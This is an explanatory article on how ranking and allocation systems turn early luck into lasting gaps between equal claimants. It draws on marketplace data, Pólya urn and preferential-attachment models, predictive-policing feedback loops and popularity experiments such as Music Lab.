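# Arbitrary, lasting inequality in AI allocation systems without demographic bias

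## What arbitrary, lasting inequality means

Arbitrary, lasting inequality is a gap between people, firms or programs that had equal claims to something scarce. No relevant difference between them explains the gap, and it does not close as the allocation repeats. Software now does much of this allocating. For example, ranking algorithms order the products in an online shop, and screening models pick which applications a recruiter will read. Discrimination is the better-known complaint about such software, but this kind of inequality can occur even when the losers do not share a sex, race or any other trait.

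Suppose two sellers join an online marketplace on the same day. They offer the same children's T-shirt at the same price, and they ship orders and answer messages equally fast. In the first week, a shopper who could just as easily have clicked on either listing buys from one of them. The marketplace ranks listings partly by past sales, so that listing now ranks slightly higher than the other. More shoppers see it, and a few of them buy. A year later, one seller has most of the orders and the other has almost none, though neither has done anything differently.

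AliExpress, where the Chinese company Alibaba connects sellers, mostly small retailers, with buyers abroad, is something like this market. In *Search and Information Frictions on Global E-Commerce Platforms*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared 1,258 listings of children's T-shirts on the site, which had grouped them by identical design into 133 groups. The top seller in a group had about 64% of the group's orders. The researchers bought shirts, had a consignment shop grade the fabric and seams, and timed the shipping and the replies to messages. In 45% of the groups, the top seller scored below the average of its small rivals on these measures, and it charged the lowest price in only 14%. A listing waited 70 to 79 days on average for its first order, then 7 to 15 days for the second and 4 to 6 for the third.

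The first order may not be the cause of that quickening. A seller may prepare for weeks and then start to advertise, in which case the advertising brings all three orders. To test this, Bai and colleagues placed one order with each of 484 listings, chosen at random from 784 that had fewer than five sales, and followed all 784 for 13 weeks. The random order did bring more orders, but only 0.1 to 0.25 extra per listing, and the effect faded after the first month. In their statistical model of the market, a seller with one sale is 4.6 times as likely as a seller with none to be among the few listings that a shopper considers. With some ten thousand listings on offer, that chance is still tiny, which is probably why one order seldom makes a winner. The year-long gap in the example requires the lucky order and then more luck before the effect of the first order fades.

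### The three conditions

A gap between claimants counts as arbitrary and lasting when their claims were equal, no relevant difference between them explains the gap, and repeated allocations do not remove it.

A claim is whatever the allocation ought to respond to, such as a seller's quality, price and service or a job applicant's ability to do the work. Large gaps in outcomes do not by themselves show that claims were equal. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms*, followed new sellers on a leading Chinese platform. Of every 10,000 who registered in 2019, about 5,070 received any visitors, 1,525 sold anything, and 62 reached the top tenth of all sellers by monthly revenue in their first month. Poor selling may not explain all of these gaps, since shoppers who had clicked on both a newcomer and an established seller in one search were more likely to buy from the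 newcomer, and newcomers had fewer returns and more repeat purchases. But the newcomers who get clicks may be the better ones, so the finding shows that some good sellers go unseen, but not how many.

After a year, the two T-shirt sellers do differ, since one has a long sales history. But the allocation itself produced that history, so treating it as a relevant difference that explains the gap would be circular, unless it gives real information about quality. In the AliExpress model it gives little. A first order cuts buyers' uncertainty about a seller's quality by only 3.3%, while it multiplies the seller's chance of appearing in a search by 4.6.

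Cases are harder to judge when being selected changes the person selected. Suppose an online agency's software happens to send its first jobs to one of two equally good translators. After a year of practice, she is the better translator. Her lead now reflects a relevant difference in skill, but that difference began with an arbitrary choice. After placing orders at random, Bai and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in prices, shipping, product descriptions and new listings, and found none worth noting. Such changes are likely in work that teaches a skill.

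"Arbitrary" also has two older senses that are easy to confuse with this one. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, drawing on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, distinguishes inconsistent, ad hoc decisions from decisions that consistently follow a rule with no good reason behind it, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Arbitrary inequality is a property of outcomes, and it can arise without either fault. A marketplace that ranks by past sales applies one rule to everybody, and the rule is sensible because past buyers' choices are some evidence of what later buyers will like. The two sellers still end up far apart, even though nothing about them explains the gap.

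### Luck that averages out and luck that lasts

Suppose every shopper chose between the two sellers by tossing a fair coin. After ten orders, the split is at least as uneven as seven to three about one time in three, and the average gap is about 2.5 orders, or 25% of the total. After a thousand orders, the average gap is about 25 orders, but only 2.5% of the total, and a split of 700 to 300 practically never happens. Each seller's share tends to get closer to one half as the number of orders grows.

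For the gap to stay at seven to three, each coin toss has to change the odds of the next. In an allocation system, this happens through a feedback loop, in which the system's past decisions shape the data behind its next ones. The loop is reinforcing when receiving more raises the chance of receiving more again. Sociologists have called this pattern the Matthew effect since 1968, and urn models, in which every ball drawn adds another of the same colour, describe it mathematically. Lock-in occurs when a claimant's early lead or setback no longer reverses in practice.

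An allocation system here is software that decides who receives something scarce, such as attention, jobs, rides, school places or orders. A claimant is anyone who competes for it, such as a video creator, seller, applicant, driver or user. Claimants can also be AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to act on their own. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 such agents formed working connections while they answered questions and debated. Types of agent that were already prominent drew more connections, and in some set-ups a weaker or equally able type ended up at the centre of the network. The experiment's protocol made prominent types more likely to come up as candidates, so part of this reinforcement was built into the design.

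Four mechanisms matter most in making arbitrary inequality last in allocation systems. The first is accumulated popularity, as in the marketplace example. The second is that a system builds records only for those it chose. An employer learns how its recruits perform but never how the rejected applicants would have done, so a mistaken low rating of a rejected applicant can stand for years. The third is tie-breaking rules, which order claimants whom the main criterion ranks equal and need no learning. If a ride-hailing app sorts equally near drivers by account number, the same driver comes last in every tie. The fourth is a single model that many deciders share. When a dozen employers screen with the same software, an applicant it misjudges is misjudged in all twelve applications, so applying elsewhere no longer gives them an independent chance.

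Arriving or answering first can create an arbitrary advantage in several ways. An early listing collects sales while it has few competitors, an early applicant gets the trial that builds a track record, and a system may break ties in favor of whoever came first.

### Measuring a gap

The standard measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one of many claimants has everything. For example, if five sellers share 100 orders, a five-by-five grid can show the difference in orders between each row's seller and each column's seller, ignoring the sign. The Gini coefficient is the average of the 25 cells divided by 40, which is twice the average number of orders per seller.

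If each seller has 20 orders, every cell is 0 and so is the coefficient. If one seller has 60 and the others have 10 each, eight cells are 50 and the rest are 0. The cells average 400/25 = 16, so the coefficient is 16/40 = 0.4. If one seller has all 100, the coefficient is 0.8, the maximum for five sellers. For n claimants, the maximum is 1 − 1/n.

One month's Gini coefficient cannot distinguish temporary luck from lasting luck. Suppose the 60–10–10–10–10 split recurs for five months. If the same seller leads every month, that seller finishes with 300 orders and the others with 50 each, and the coefficient for the whole period is still 0.4. If a different seller leads each month, everybody finishes with 100 orders and the coefficient is 0, although each month was just as unequal. The coefficient also doesn't measure arbitrariness, since a Gini of 0.4 may be due to the leading seller's better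 shirts.

### Equal chances and equal results

On the first day the two sellers had the same chance of the first order, but by the end of the year their results were very different. Economists call fairness in the chances *ex ante* and fairness in the results *ex post*. According to *On picking sequences for chores* (2022), a paper on dividing unwanted tasks, ex-post notions concern the final allocation, however it came about, while ex-ante notions concern all the allocations the procedure might have produced.

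An allocation rule can be fair in expectation and still produce very unequal results. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) analyses a rule that gives each good to one of n people, each with probability 1/n. If a person values all the goods together at V, the expected value to her of each person's bundle, including her own, is V/n, so nobody has grounds for envy beforehand. But with two people and ten goods, one of them gets everything about once in 500 runs. Randomness also does not help with guarantees that must hold for every possible result. The paper proves that when goods come up for allocation one after another, any such guarantee offered by a random rule can also be offered by some non-random rule.

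Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that democratic societies usually hold to equal treatment ex post but accept some policies that are equal only ex ante, notably randomised experiments. Participants in these experiments face the same odds but receive different treatments, and that difference makes the experiments informative.

A coin toss for each order gives both sellers equal chances at every order. Reinforcement gives them equal chances only at the first, and after that one seller faces worse odds because of a toss that neither knew was taking place. Someone who thinks only the chances at the start matter could argue that the losing seller entered a fair lottery and has no complaint, and no measurement can settle whether that is right. Buyers have a stake either way, because in nearly half of the T-shirt groups, the seller who took the most orders scored worse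 than the small rivals did on average.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Group fairness compares the outcomes or error rates of groups that differ in such an attribute. Auditors often reduce the comparison to an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) points out that such measures ignore individual differences. Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women with equal claims join the marketplace, and ten men and ten women get nearly all the orders. The other 180 sellers get almost nothing, even though the two groups do equally well.

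Individual fairness is the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it an exact form. Let d(x, y) measure how far apart two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference upwards, and let M(x) be the chances of each outcome that the system gives to person x. The system is individually fair if, for every pair,

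D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between two sets of chances. With a yes-or-no outcome, D can simply be the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by ten percentage points at most; if they are 0 apart, their chances must be equal. Dwork and colleagues also give examples in which groups come out equal while the result for an individual is blatantly unfair.

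This definition comes much closer to capturing the case of the two sellers, but it depends on two prior choices. The first is the measure d, which has to leave out past sales. Otherwise the early winner and the early loser stop being similar, and the ranking passes. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the measure, and they count justifying its availability among the hardest parts of their framework. The second choice is what counts as the outcome. The marketplace fails from the second order on if the outcome is a single appearance in a shopper's search, but it passes if the outcome is a whole year's trade, because both sellers had an equal chance of dominating.

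Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the broader objection that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. Luck with lasting effects is a fair example, because most of the harm builds up from one decision to the next.

### How experiments approximate identical claimants

No two sellers are identical, and job applicants differ even more. Listings vary in their photographs, wording and time of posting. Even among shirts that AliExpress itself had grouped by design, Bai and colleagues found considerable differences in quality within groups. Comparing look-alike listings removes differences in shoppers' taste for a design, and grading the goods removes some of the remaining differences, but an unmeasured difference can always remain.

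Random assignment avoids the problem because it does not need identical individuals. The 300 listings that received no order from the researchers and the 484 that did differed in many ways, but the researchers assigned the orders at random, so those differences roughly balance between the groups. The result holds only for averages, and the experiment cannot show whether a particular seller would have prospered with one more early order.

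Rerunning an allocation comes closest to comparing identical claimants, because it compares each claimant with itself. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), each AI agent picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and recommended the ones it liked. Each of 13 language models was tested in parallel worlds, separate runs that started every song at zero recommendations and kept their own counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the running counts beside randomly ordered titles. In eight more, the counts also set the order of the list. A song's lyrics are the same in every world, so they cannot be the reason it succeeds in one and fails in another.

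A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share between worlds. It was close to zero among agents who saw no counts, and higher for all 13 models once the counts were visible. This design requires a market that someone can restart from scratch, which rules out AliExpress and every working job market. The experiment also has to end at some point, and Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that popularity in their worlds might have moved back towards the songs' own appeal over a longer run.

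## How reinforcement turns early luck into a lasting gap

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is the easiest market model to restart from scratch. It starts with two coloured balls and keeps the reinforcement from the T-shirt example, but leaves out every other influence, such as quality, price and advertising. Any gap that opens comes from luck and reinforcement alone.

### The Pólya urn

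The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, one for each seller. Each order is a blind draw from the urn, so a seller's chance of getting it equals its share of the balls. The drawn ball then goes back with another of the same colour. Each seller has a 1/2 chance of winning the first order. If red wins it, red has two of the three balls and wins the second order with probability 2/3.

Red wins both of the first two orders with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Black does so with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one order each. Likewise, after n orders, every number of red wins from 0 to n is equally likely. A particular sequence in which red wins k of the n orders has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whichever orders those are. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so red wins exactly k orders with probability 1/(n + 1). Red is therefore as likely to win 90 of a hundred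 orders as 50, whereas a hundred tosses of a fair coin practically never split worse than 75–25.

As the draws continue, red's share of the balls settles to a fixed value, which is uniformly random between 0 and 1. If two identical sellers receive orders this way, one of them ends with more than three quarters of the orders half the time, and with more than 95% one time in ten. Restarting the process gives a new value, much as the same songs had a different history in each parallel world of the Music Lab experiment, described in the next section.

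The undergraduate textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) notes the puzzle that this process does not favour extreme splits, even though the rich get richer. Red's lead grows in balls but not, on average, in share. Suppose red has a share x of N balls. With probability x its share rises to (xN + 1)/(N + 1), and with probability 1 − x it falls to xN/(N + 1). The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly x. But one draw can move the share less as the urn fills. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points, and a draw from an urn of a thousand balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point, so the first few draws more or less decide the result.

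Lock-in happens quickly. Black has a 9% chance of finishing ahead of red when it has three of ten balls, but only about a one in 40,000 chance when it has 30 of 100, the same share.

The starting balls matter as much as the early draws. If red starts with a balls and black with b, the final share follows the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1). With ten balls each, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.11, compared with 0.29 with one ball each, and the chance that either seller ends with more than three quarters of the total is less than one in fifty. Early luck therefore matters most when a single success is large relative to what the claimants already had. In a marketplace, the starting balls are the part of the ranking formula that does not depend on past sales, such as a default score for new listings. Raising that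 score from one order's worth to ten narrows the spread considerably, but two identical sellers will still usually end up with different shares.

When identical claimants start with one ball each, every possible division of the total is equally likely. As the number of claimants grows, the Gini coefficient tends to 0.5, the top tenth holds about a third of everything, and the bottom half holds about 15%. If they start with ten balls each, the Gini coefficient is about 0.18. These figures are a useful baseline for the inequality to expect among identical claimants.

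The AliExpress groups of look-alike T-shirts averaged nine or ten listings. In an urn with that many colours, the leading colour has a share of about 30% on average, while the leading AliExpress sellers had about 64%. The difference could come from reinforcement stronger than the urn's, from newcomers starting with less than one order's worth of visibility, or from real differences between sellers.

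### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

In the urn, the chance of the next success is proportional to past success. Real systems may respond more or less steeply than that. A common way to describe the difference is an exponent g: if two sellers have n₁ and n₂ past orders, the first gets the next order with probability

n₁^g / (n₁^g + n₂^g).

When g = 0, past orders have no effect, and when g = 1, the process is a Pólya urn. The table applies the formula to a seller with 60% of past orders, then shows what happens to a small gap between the two sellers' shares.

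| Exponent g | Leader's chance of the next order | Small gap in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | halves each time total orders grow fourfold |
| 0.9 | 59% | halves each time they grow about a thousandfold |
| 1 | 60% | stays the same on average |
| 1.1 | 61% | doubles each time they grow about a thousandfold |
| 2 | 69% | doubles each time they double |

So shares eventually even out when g is below 1, and one seller takes almost everything when g is above 1. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) proves that when g > 1, one of the two sellers gets all but a finite number of the orders. The proof gives each seller a separate clock, on which the wait after the nth order is random and averages 1/n^g. When both sellers' orders are put in time order, they follow the formula above exactly. The average wait for infinitely many orders is 1 + 1/2^g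 + 1/3^g + ..., which is finite for g > 1. One seller therefore reaches infinitely many orders while the other still has a finite number. At g = 2, starting with one order each, the seller that wins the next order also wins every later one in 54% of runs.

There is a second threshold at g = 1/2. When g is between 1/2 and 1, the shares converge to one half, but one seller eventually takes a permanent lead. That lead in orders grows like N^g, where N is the total number of orders, which is faster than the swings of about √N that ordinary luck produces. When g is below 1/2, the lead keeps changing hands forever. This matters wherever a system rewards rank rather than share, for example by showing only the top listing.

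Oliveira (2018) proved in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when g > 1, a seller with more than half of a large number of orders will very probably keep at least about that share. When g is close to 1, a monopoly can still take a long time to become visible.

Scientific citations provide evidence on the exponent in a real population. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved a version in which new members keep arriving and each links to an earlier one. Again, an exponent above 1 leaves a single member linked to nearly all the others. They compared the solution with data on 783,339 papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. That maximum fits an exponent of about 0.86, but it fits strict proportionality equally well if papers with few links follow a slightly different rule, so it doesn't show whether the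 exponent for citations is 1 or below 1. In the two-seller formula, a gap at g = 0.86 halves only when total orders grow about 140-fold, and few sellers could wait that long.

### Increasing returns

Lock-in can also occur when every chooser is rational and fully informed. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and every adoption makes a technology more useful to the next buyer. At first each buyer follows their natural preference, so A's lead moves up or down by one at random with each purchase. If B-lovers value B ten units more than A, and each earlier adoption adds one unit to a technology's value, then B-lovers will also choose A once it is eleven adoptions ahead, and so will every later buyer. If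 A-lovers likewise switch when B is eleven ahead, one of the two technologies locks in after 121 buyers on average.

Arthur concluded from this that the winner may be the worse technology, that a modest subsidy may not dislodge it, that no one can predict it even by knowing all the buyers' preferences, and that small early events do not average out. In one of his examples, drivers settle on one side of the road in the same way on an island where cars are new. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse.

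Economists call this pattern increasing returns. It differs from the T-shirt market in a way that matters for fairness, because adoption improves the product in Arthur's model, while a T-shirt doesn't improve when more people buy it. A late buyer who picks the leader in Arthur's model therefore gets something better, as does a client who hires the translator whose first jobs gave her practice.

### The advantage of arriving first

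So far all claimants have started together. When they arrive one after another, an early arrival gains even without any luck. Preferential attachment is the rule that a newcomer links to existing members with probability proportional to the links they already have. Barabási, Albert and Jeong, in *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, worked out the average result. One member joins at each step and makes m links. After t steps there are mt links with two ends each, so a member with k links has a share k/(2mt) of all link ends. It can expect m times that share in new links at the next step, which is k/(2t). A quantity that grows at the rate k/(2t) grows as the square root of t. A member who arrived at step s therefore has, on average,

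k = m√(t/s)

links at step t, counting the m that it made on arrival. If it joined when the network had 1% of its present size, that is √100 = 10 times a newcomer's number.

Part of this gap comes from age. If newcomers chose whom to link to at random, the same member would still have had longer to collect links and would have m(1 + ln(t/s)) of them, about 5.6 times a newcomer's number. Reinforcement raises the ratio to 10. The difference is larger for earlier arrivals. A member who joined at 0.01% of today's size has about 10 times a newcomer's links under random choice and 100 times under preferential attachment.

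Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested the prediction on 2,407 physics papers about networks, published between 1998 and 2008. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08. A model in which a paper's chance of a citation is proportional to its past citations plus a constant fitted both the overall spread of citations and their decline with publication date. The constant has the same role as the starting balls in the urn, and a smaller constant gives early papers a larger advantage.

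Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, showed a similar effect over 24 years, but papers on adult neural stem cells showed none, probably because they joined an older field instead of starting a new one. More of the late papers on networks were highly cited than the model predicts. Newman points out that the first paper on a topic often deserves credit for being first, so the gap between early and late papers is not entirely arbitrary.

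A scientist's name can carry an advantage from one paper to the next, because a famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for work of the same quality. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in *The Matthew effect in science* (1968). Much of the evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who described the effect and had benefited from it themselves.

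In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton examined cases where scientists had nearly equal claims to credit, such as joint papers and discoveries that several people had made independently. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, for instance, wrote two papers together and published them back to back. The one with the better-known Lewontin as senior author was cited about 525 times, and the other about 310 times. One pair proves little, because the more-cited paper gave the results of a method described in the other, and readers may have needed the results more. Merton also warned against assuming that gaps widen indefinitely, writing that they do so only "until dampened by countervailing processes".

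### Police patrols as an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from an urn decides which area the officer visits. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The assumptions favour the software, since the officer discovers crime at exactly the true rate and nobody records anything falsely.

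If the two areas are identical, days without a crime don't change the urn, so the model is an ordinary Pólya urn that updates less often. The first area's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from Beta(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of records that the first and second areas started with. The two areas' shares therefore need not become equal, however long the software runs.

Now suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. The correct split of patrols is 47.6% to 52.4%, but Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share approaches 100% with probability 1. For each ball it already has in the urn, B gains new balls at 1.1 times A's rate, and that advantage compounds.

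Compounding at such a rate is very slow, though. The ratio of A's records to B's falls by half only when B's records have grown about 2,000-fold, so over any realistic period the split between two nearly equal areas would depend more on early luck than on the one-point difference. Forgetting old records speeds up the process, and Ensign and colleagues included it in simulations using data from Oakland, California. Two areas had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. By the end of a thousand simulated days, the first area received all of them. When the same area was paired with a much less policed one, its rate would have justified 61.0% of patrols, but it again ended up with all of them.

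Residents' reports weaken the loop because they reach the police from both areas, wherever the officer is. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 10% area 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. The error is larger when the areas differ more. For the Oakland pairs, the formula gives about 60% where 56.7% would be correct, and 66% where 61.0% would be correct. Reports remove the error only if discoveries get no weight.

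Changing the inputs does remove it. After a discovery, the corrected procedure draws a second ball and adds the record only if the two colours differ. Let x be A's share of the balls. The chance of adding an A ball is then x × 0.10 × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the current split, and the urn converges to the correct ratio. In practice this means discarding 90% of the discoveries from an area that gets 90% of the patrols. Residents' reports don't need this filter, but reports from the two areas have to count equally.

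Ensign and colleagues then applied the filter to an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles used, without changing its internal workings. In 300 simulated years, the unfiltered patrol rates fluctuated wildly and missed the correct shares. The filtered rates were still very noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

The correction depends on reports and discoveries following true crime rates, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reports do not. In a later simulation for Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, the forecasts marked fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, even though the data came from victims rather than patrols. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that traditional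 hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, also amplified its own bias. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over that period but built up bias faster. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had found.

### When leading brings a bonus

Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, modeled two initially identical groups competing for college places over many generations. Some members of each group are qualified. The college has places for a fraction α of the whole population. It takes qualified applicants first and treats equally qualified members of the two groups alike. An admitted person's successor in the next generation is qualified with probability p. A rejected but qualified person's successor is qualified with a lower probability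 q, and a rejected unqualified person's successor never is.

Under these symmetric rules, the groups return to parity on average, with a share αp of each group qualified. For α = 0.3, p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, that share is 27%, even if one group starts at 10% and the other at 70%. But chance keeps opening new gaps, which then close again. With places for a tenth of the population and about a hundred people in each group, the widest gap over a hundred generations averaged about half the maximum on the scale Pokharel and colleagues used. It was close to the maximum with ten people per group and shrank towards zero in very large groups. Gaps also took longer to close when college had a stronger effect (p closer to 1).

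In the second version, luck alone decides which group takes the lead, and rejected members of that group get a small extra chance ε of becoming qualified, perhaps because they have better-connected friends. The gap is then permanent for any ε above zero. With α = 0.3, p = 0.9, q = 0 and ε = 0.03, the qualified share settles at about 35% in the leading group and 20% in the other. If ε reaches 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α), which is 0.15 here, the trailing group ends with nobody qualified.

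The theorem describes averages and assumes that one group keeps the bonus throughout, so in a small population the other group could still take the lead by chance. Pokharel and colleagues also simulated groups of 500 with continuous ability scores for 500 generations. Without a bonus, each group got about half of the places. With an average bonus of 0.06 initial standard deviations of ability, the leading group got about 60%.

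### When a gap fades, freezes or grows

In all of these models, what happens to the gap depends on whether the leader's chance of the next success is below, equal to, or above its present share. If a leader has 60% of past orders, the gap fades when its chance of getting the next one is 58%, stays at whatever size luck produced when the chance is exactly 60%, and grows when it is 62%.

Anything that reaches claimants regardless of their past success lowers the leader's chance below its share. Residents' reports do this in the policing model, and a fixed share of random exposure would do it in a marketplace. An exponent below 1 has the same effect, as does an advantage that only partly carries over to the next round, such as the advantage from a college place when p is below 1. An exponent above 1, a bonus for leading and a small real difference in quality all push the leader's chance above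 its share.

Limiting the system's memory can make the inequality worse. If the urn always holds a hundred balls, with each new ball replacing a randomly chosen old one, single draws never stop affecting the share, which keeps changing at random until one colour has disappeared. Starting from 50–50, that takes about 7,000 draws on average. A system that ranks by a rolling window of recent sales could therefore drive one of two identical sellers out altogether, whereas with a full history the gap between them would have settled at a fixed level.

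In practice, it is hard to tell whether an early gap is fading or will last. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports on communities of AI agents that chose among scientific papers and could see what earlier agents had chosen. A paper that was ten percentage points ahead in one community over the first ten visits was about three points ahead there over the next ninety, after allowing for how attractive the paper was in general. This drop is consistent with a gap that is disappearing, but also with one that lasts. If each visit counts as one draw, an ordinary Pólya urn that starts with about 22 balls would show the same drop from ten points to three and then, on average, no further decline.

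## Popularity and exposure in recommender systems

Whether an early lead fades or lasts depends on how strongly it affects the next choice. Experiments can measure this effect when people choose songs, videos or products. People usually make such choices through a recommender system, software that selects and orders what each person sees. Many of these systems allocate exposure partly by popularity. According to *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, popularity is an easy stand-in for quality that works as long as good items become popular early. The best evidence on what happens when good items don't become popular early comes from an experiment that ran the same market eight times.

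### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. The software randomly assigned a fifth of them to see only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into one of eight parallel worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

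The researchers ran this experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first time, every visitor saw the songs in random order. The second time, the eight worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top and ties in random order.

Visitors were more likely to listen to songs with high download counts, especially when the list was sorted by those counts. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that in the first experiment, where the list was not sorted by downloads, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was most popular at the time, against 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second, where it was, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. The Gini coefficient of downloads ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the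 first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the eight worlds of the second. Among second-experiment visitors who saw no counts, it was 0.19. The songs' average ranks were similar in the two experiments (the correlation was 0.93), so sorting widened the gaps between songs without much changing which songs tended to do well.

A song that does well on average can still do badly in a particular world. Unpredictability, the measure that Hashemi and colleagues used for the AI agents' songs, captures this. Let m(i, j) be song i's share of all downloads in world j. The song's own unpredictability is

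u(i) = the average of |m(i, j) − m(i, k)| over all pairs of worlds j and k,

and U is the average of u(i) over the 48 songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. With only three worlds, a song that took 10% of the downloads in one, 4% in another and 1% in the last would have gaps of 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, and an unpredictability of 6 points.

Some of this variation would occur even if nobody saw counts, because two groups of 700 people never download exactly the same songs. To measure that part, Salganik, Dodds and Watts randomly split the 1,400 or so visitors who saw no counts into two halves and compared the songs' shares between them, repeating this a thousand times. In both experiments, U was clearly higher in the worlds with counts. It was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the unsorted one, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The songs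 that were most popular without counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but nearly every other outcome occurred.

Early downloads seem to have helped a song mainly by getting it heard. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and concluded that a song's popularity affected whether visitors listened to it, but not whether they downloaded it after listening. A third run of Music Lab fits this account. Its 2,930 participants were older and more international, and they listened to about twice as many songs each. Inequality was about as high as in the second experiment, but unpredictability (U) was lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because the extra listening prevented appealing songs from going unheard.

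Because each world's history shapes its outcome, the early downloads in a world should help predict its eventual winner. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) derived a rule for identifying the winner early. The rule had considerable but not perfect success on data they had not used to build it.

### Artificial head starts

Music Lab let early leads arise by themselves, but other experiments assigned them, which shows the effect of a lead more directly. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let two worlds run for a while and then inverted the popularity list, so that new visitors saw the least downloaded song at the top with the highest count. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs recovered. In the second half of the period after the inversion, the song that had been top beat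 the song that had been bottom by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) randomly gave zero, one or four donations to projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had not yet received any. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that projects given four donations later collected 8.2 times as many donations as projects given none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects given one, a difference small enough to be chance. The first donation therefore helped much more than each of the next three. The gifts had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, a product review site, the same team gave some good reviews four positive ratings. Those reviews later collected about 1.2 times as many positive ratings as reviews given none, and slightly fewer than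 reviews given one.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a site similar to the discussion forum Reddit one upvote, one downvote or no vote. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments given an upvote drew more upvotes afterwards. Comments given a downvote drew more downvotes but also more upvotes, and ended up about level with comments given no vote. Readers seem to have corrected the undeserved downvotes but not the undeserved upvotes, so the advantage from a random upvote lasted longer than the disadvantage from a random downvote.

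### How far crowds correct themselves

None of these head starts led to a permanent monopoly, and van de Rijt argues that they usually don't. He applies the test from the urn models, which is whether the leader's chance of getting the next choice at least matches its current share. The Kickstarter gifts failed it. Four donations against one is an 80% share, but later donations split 66% to 34%, so the leader's share was shrinking.

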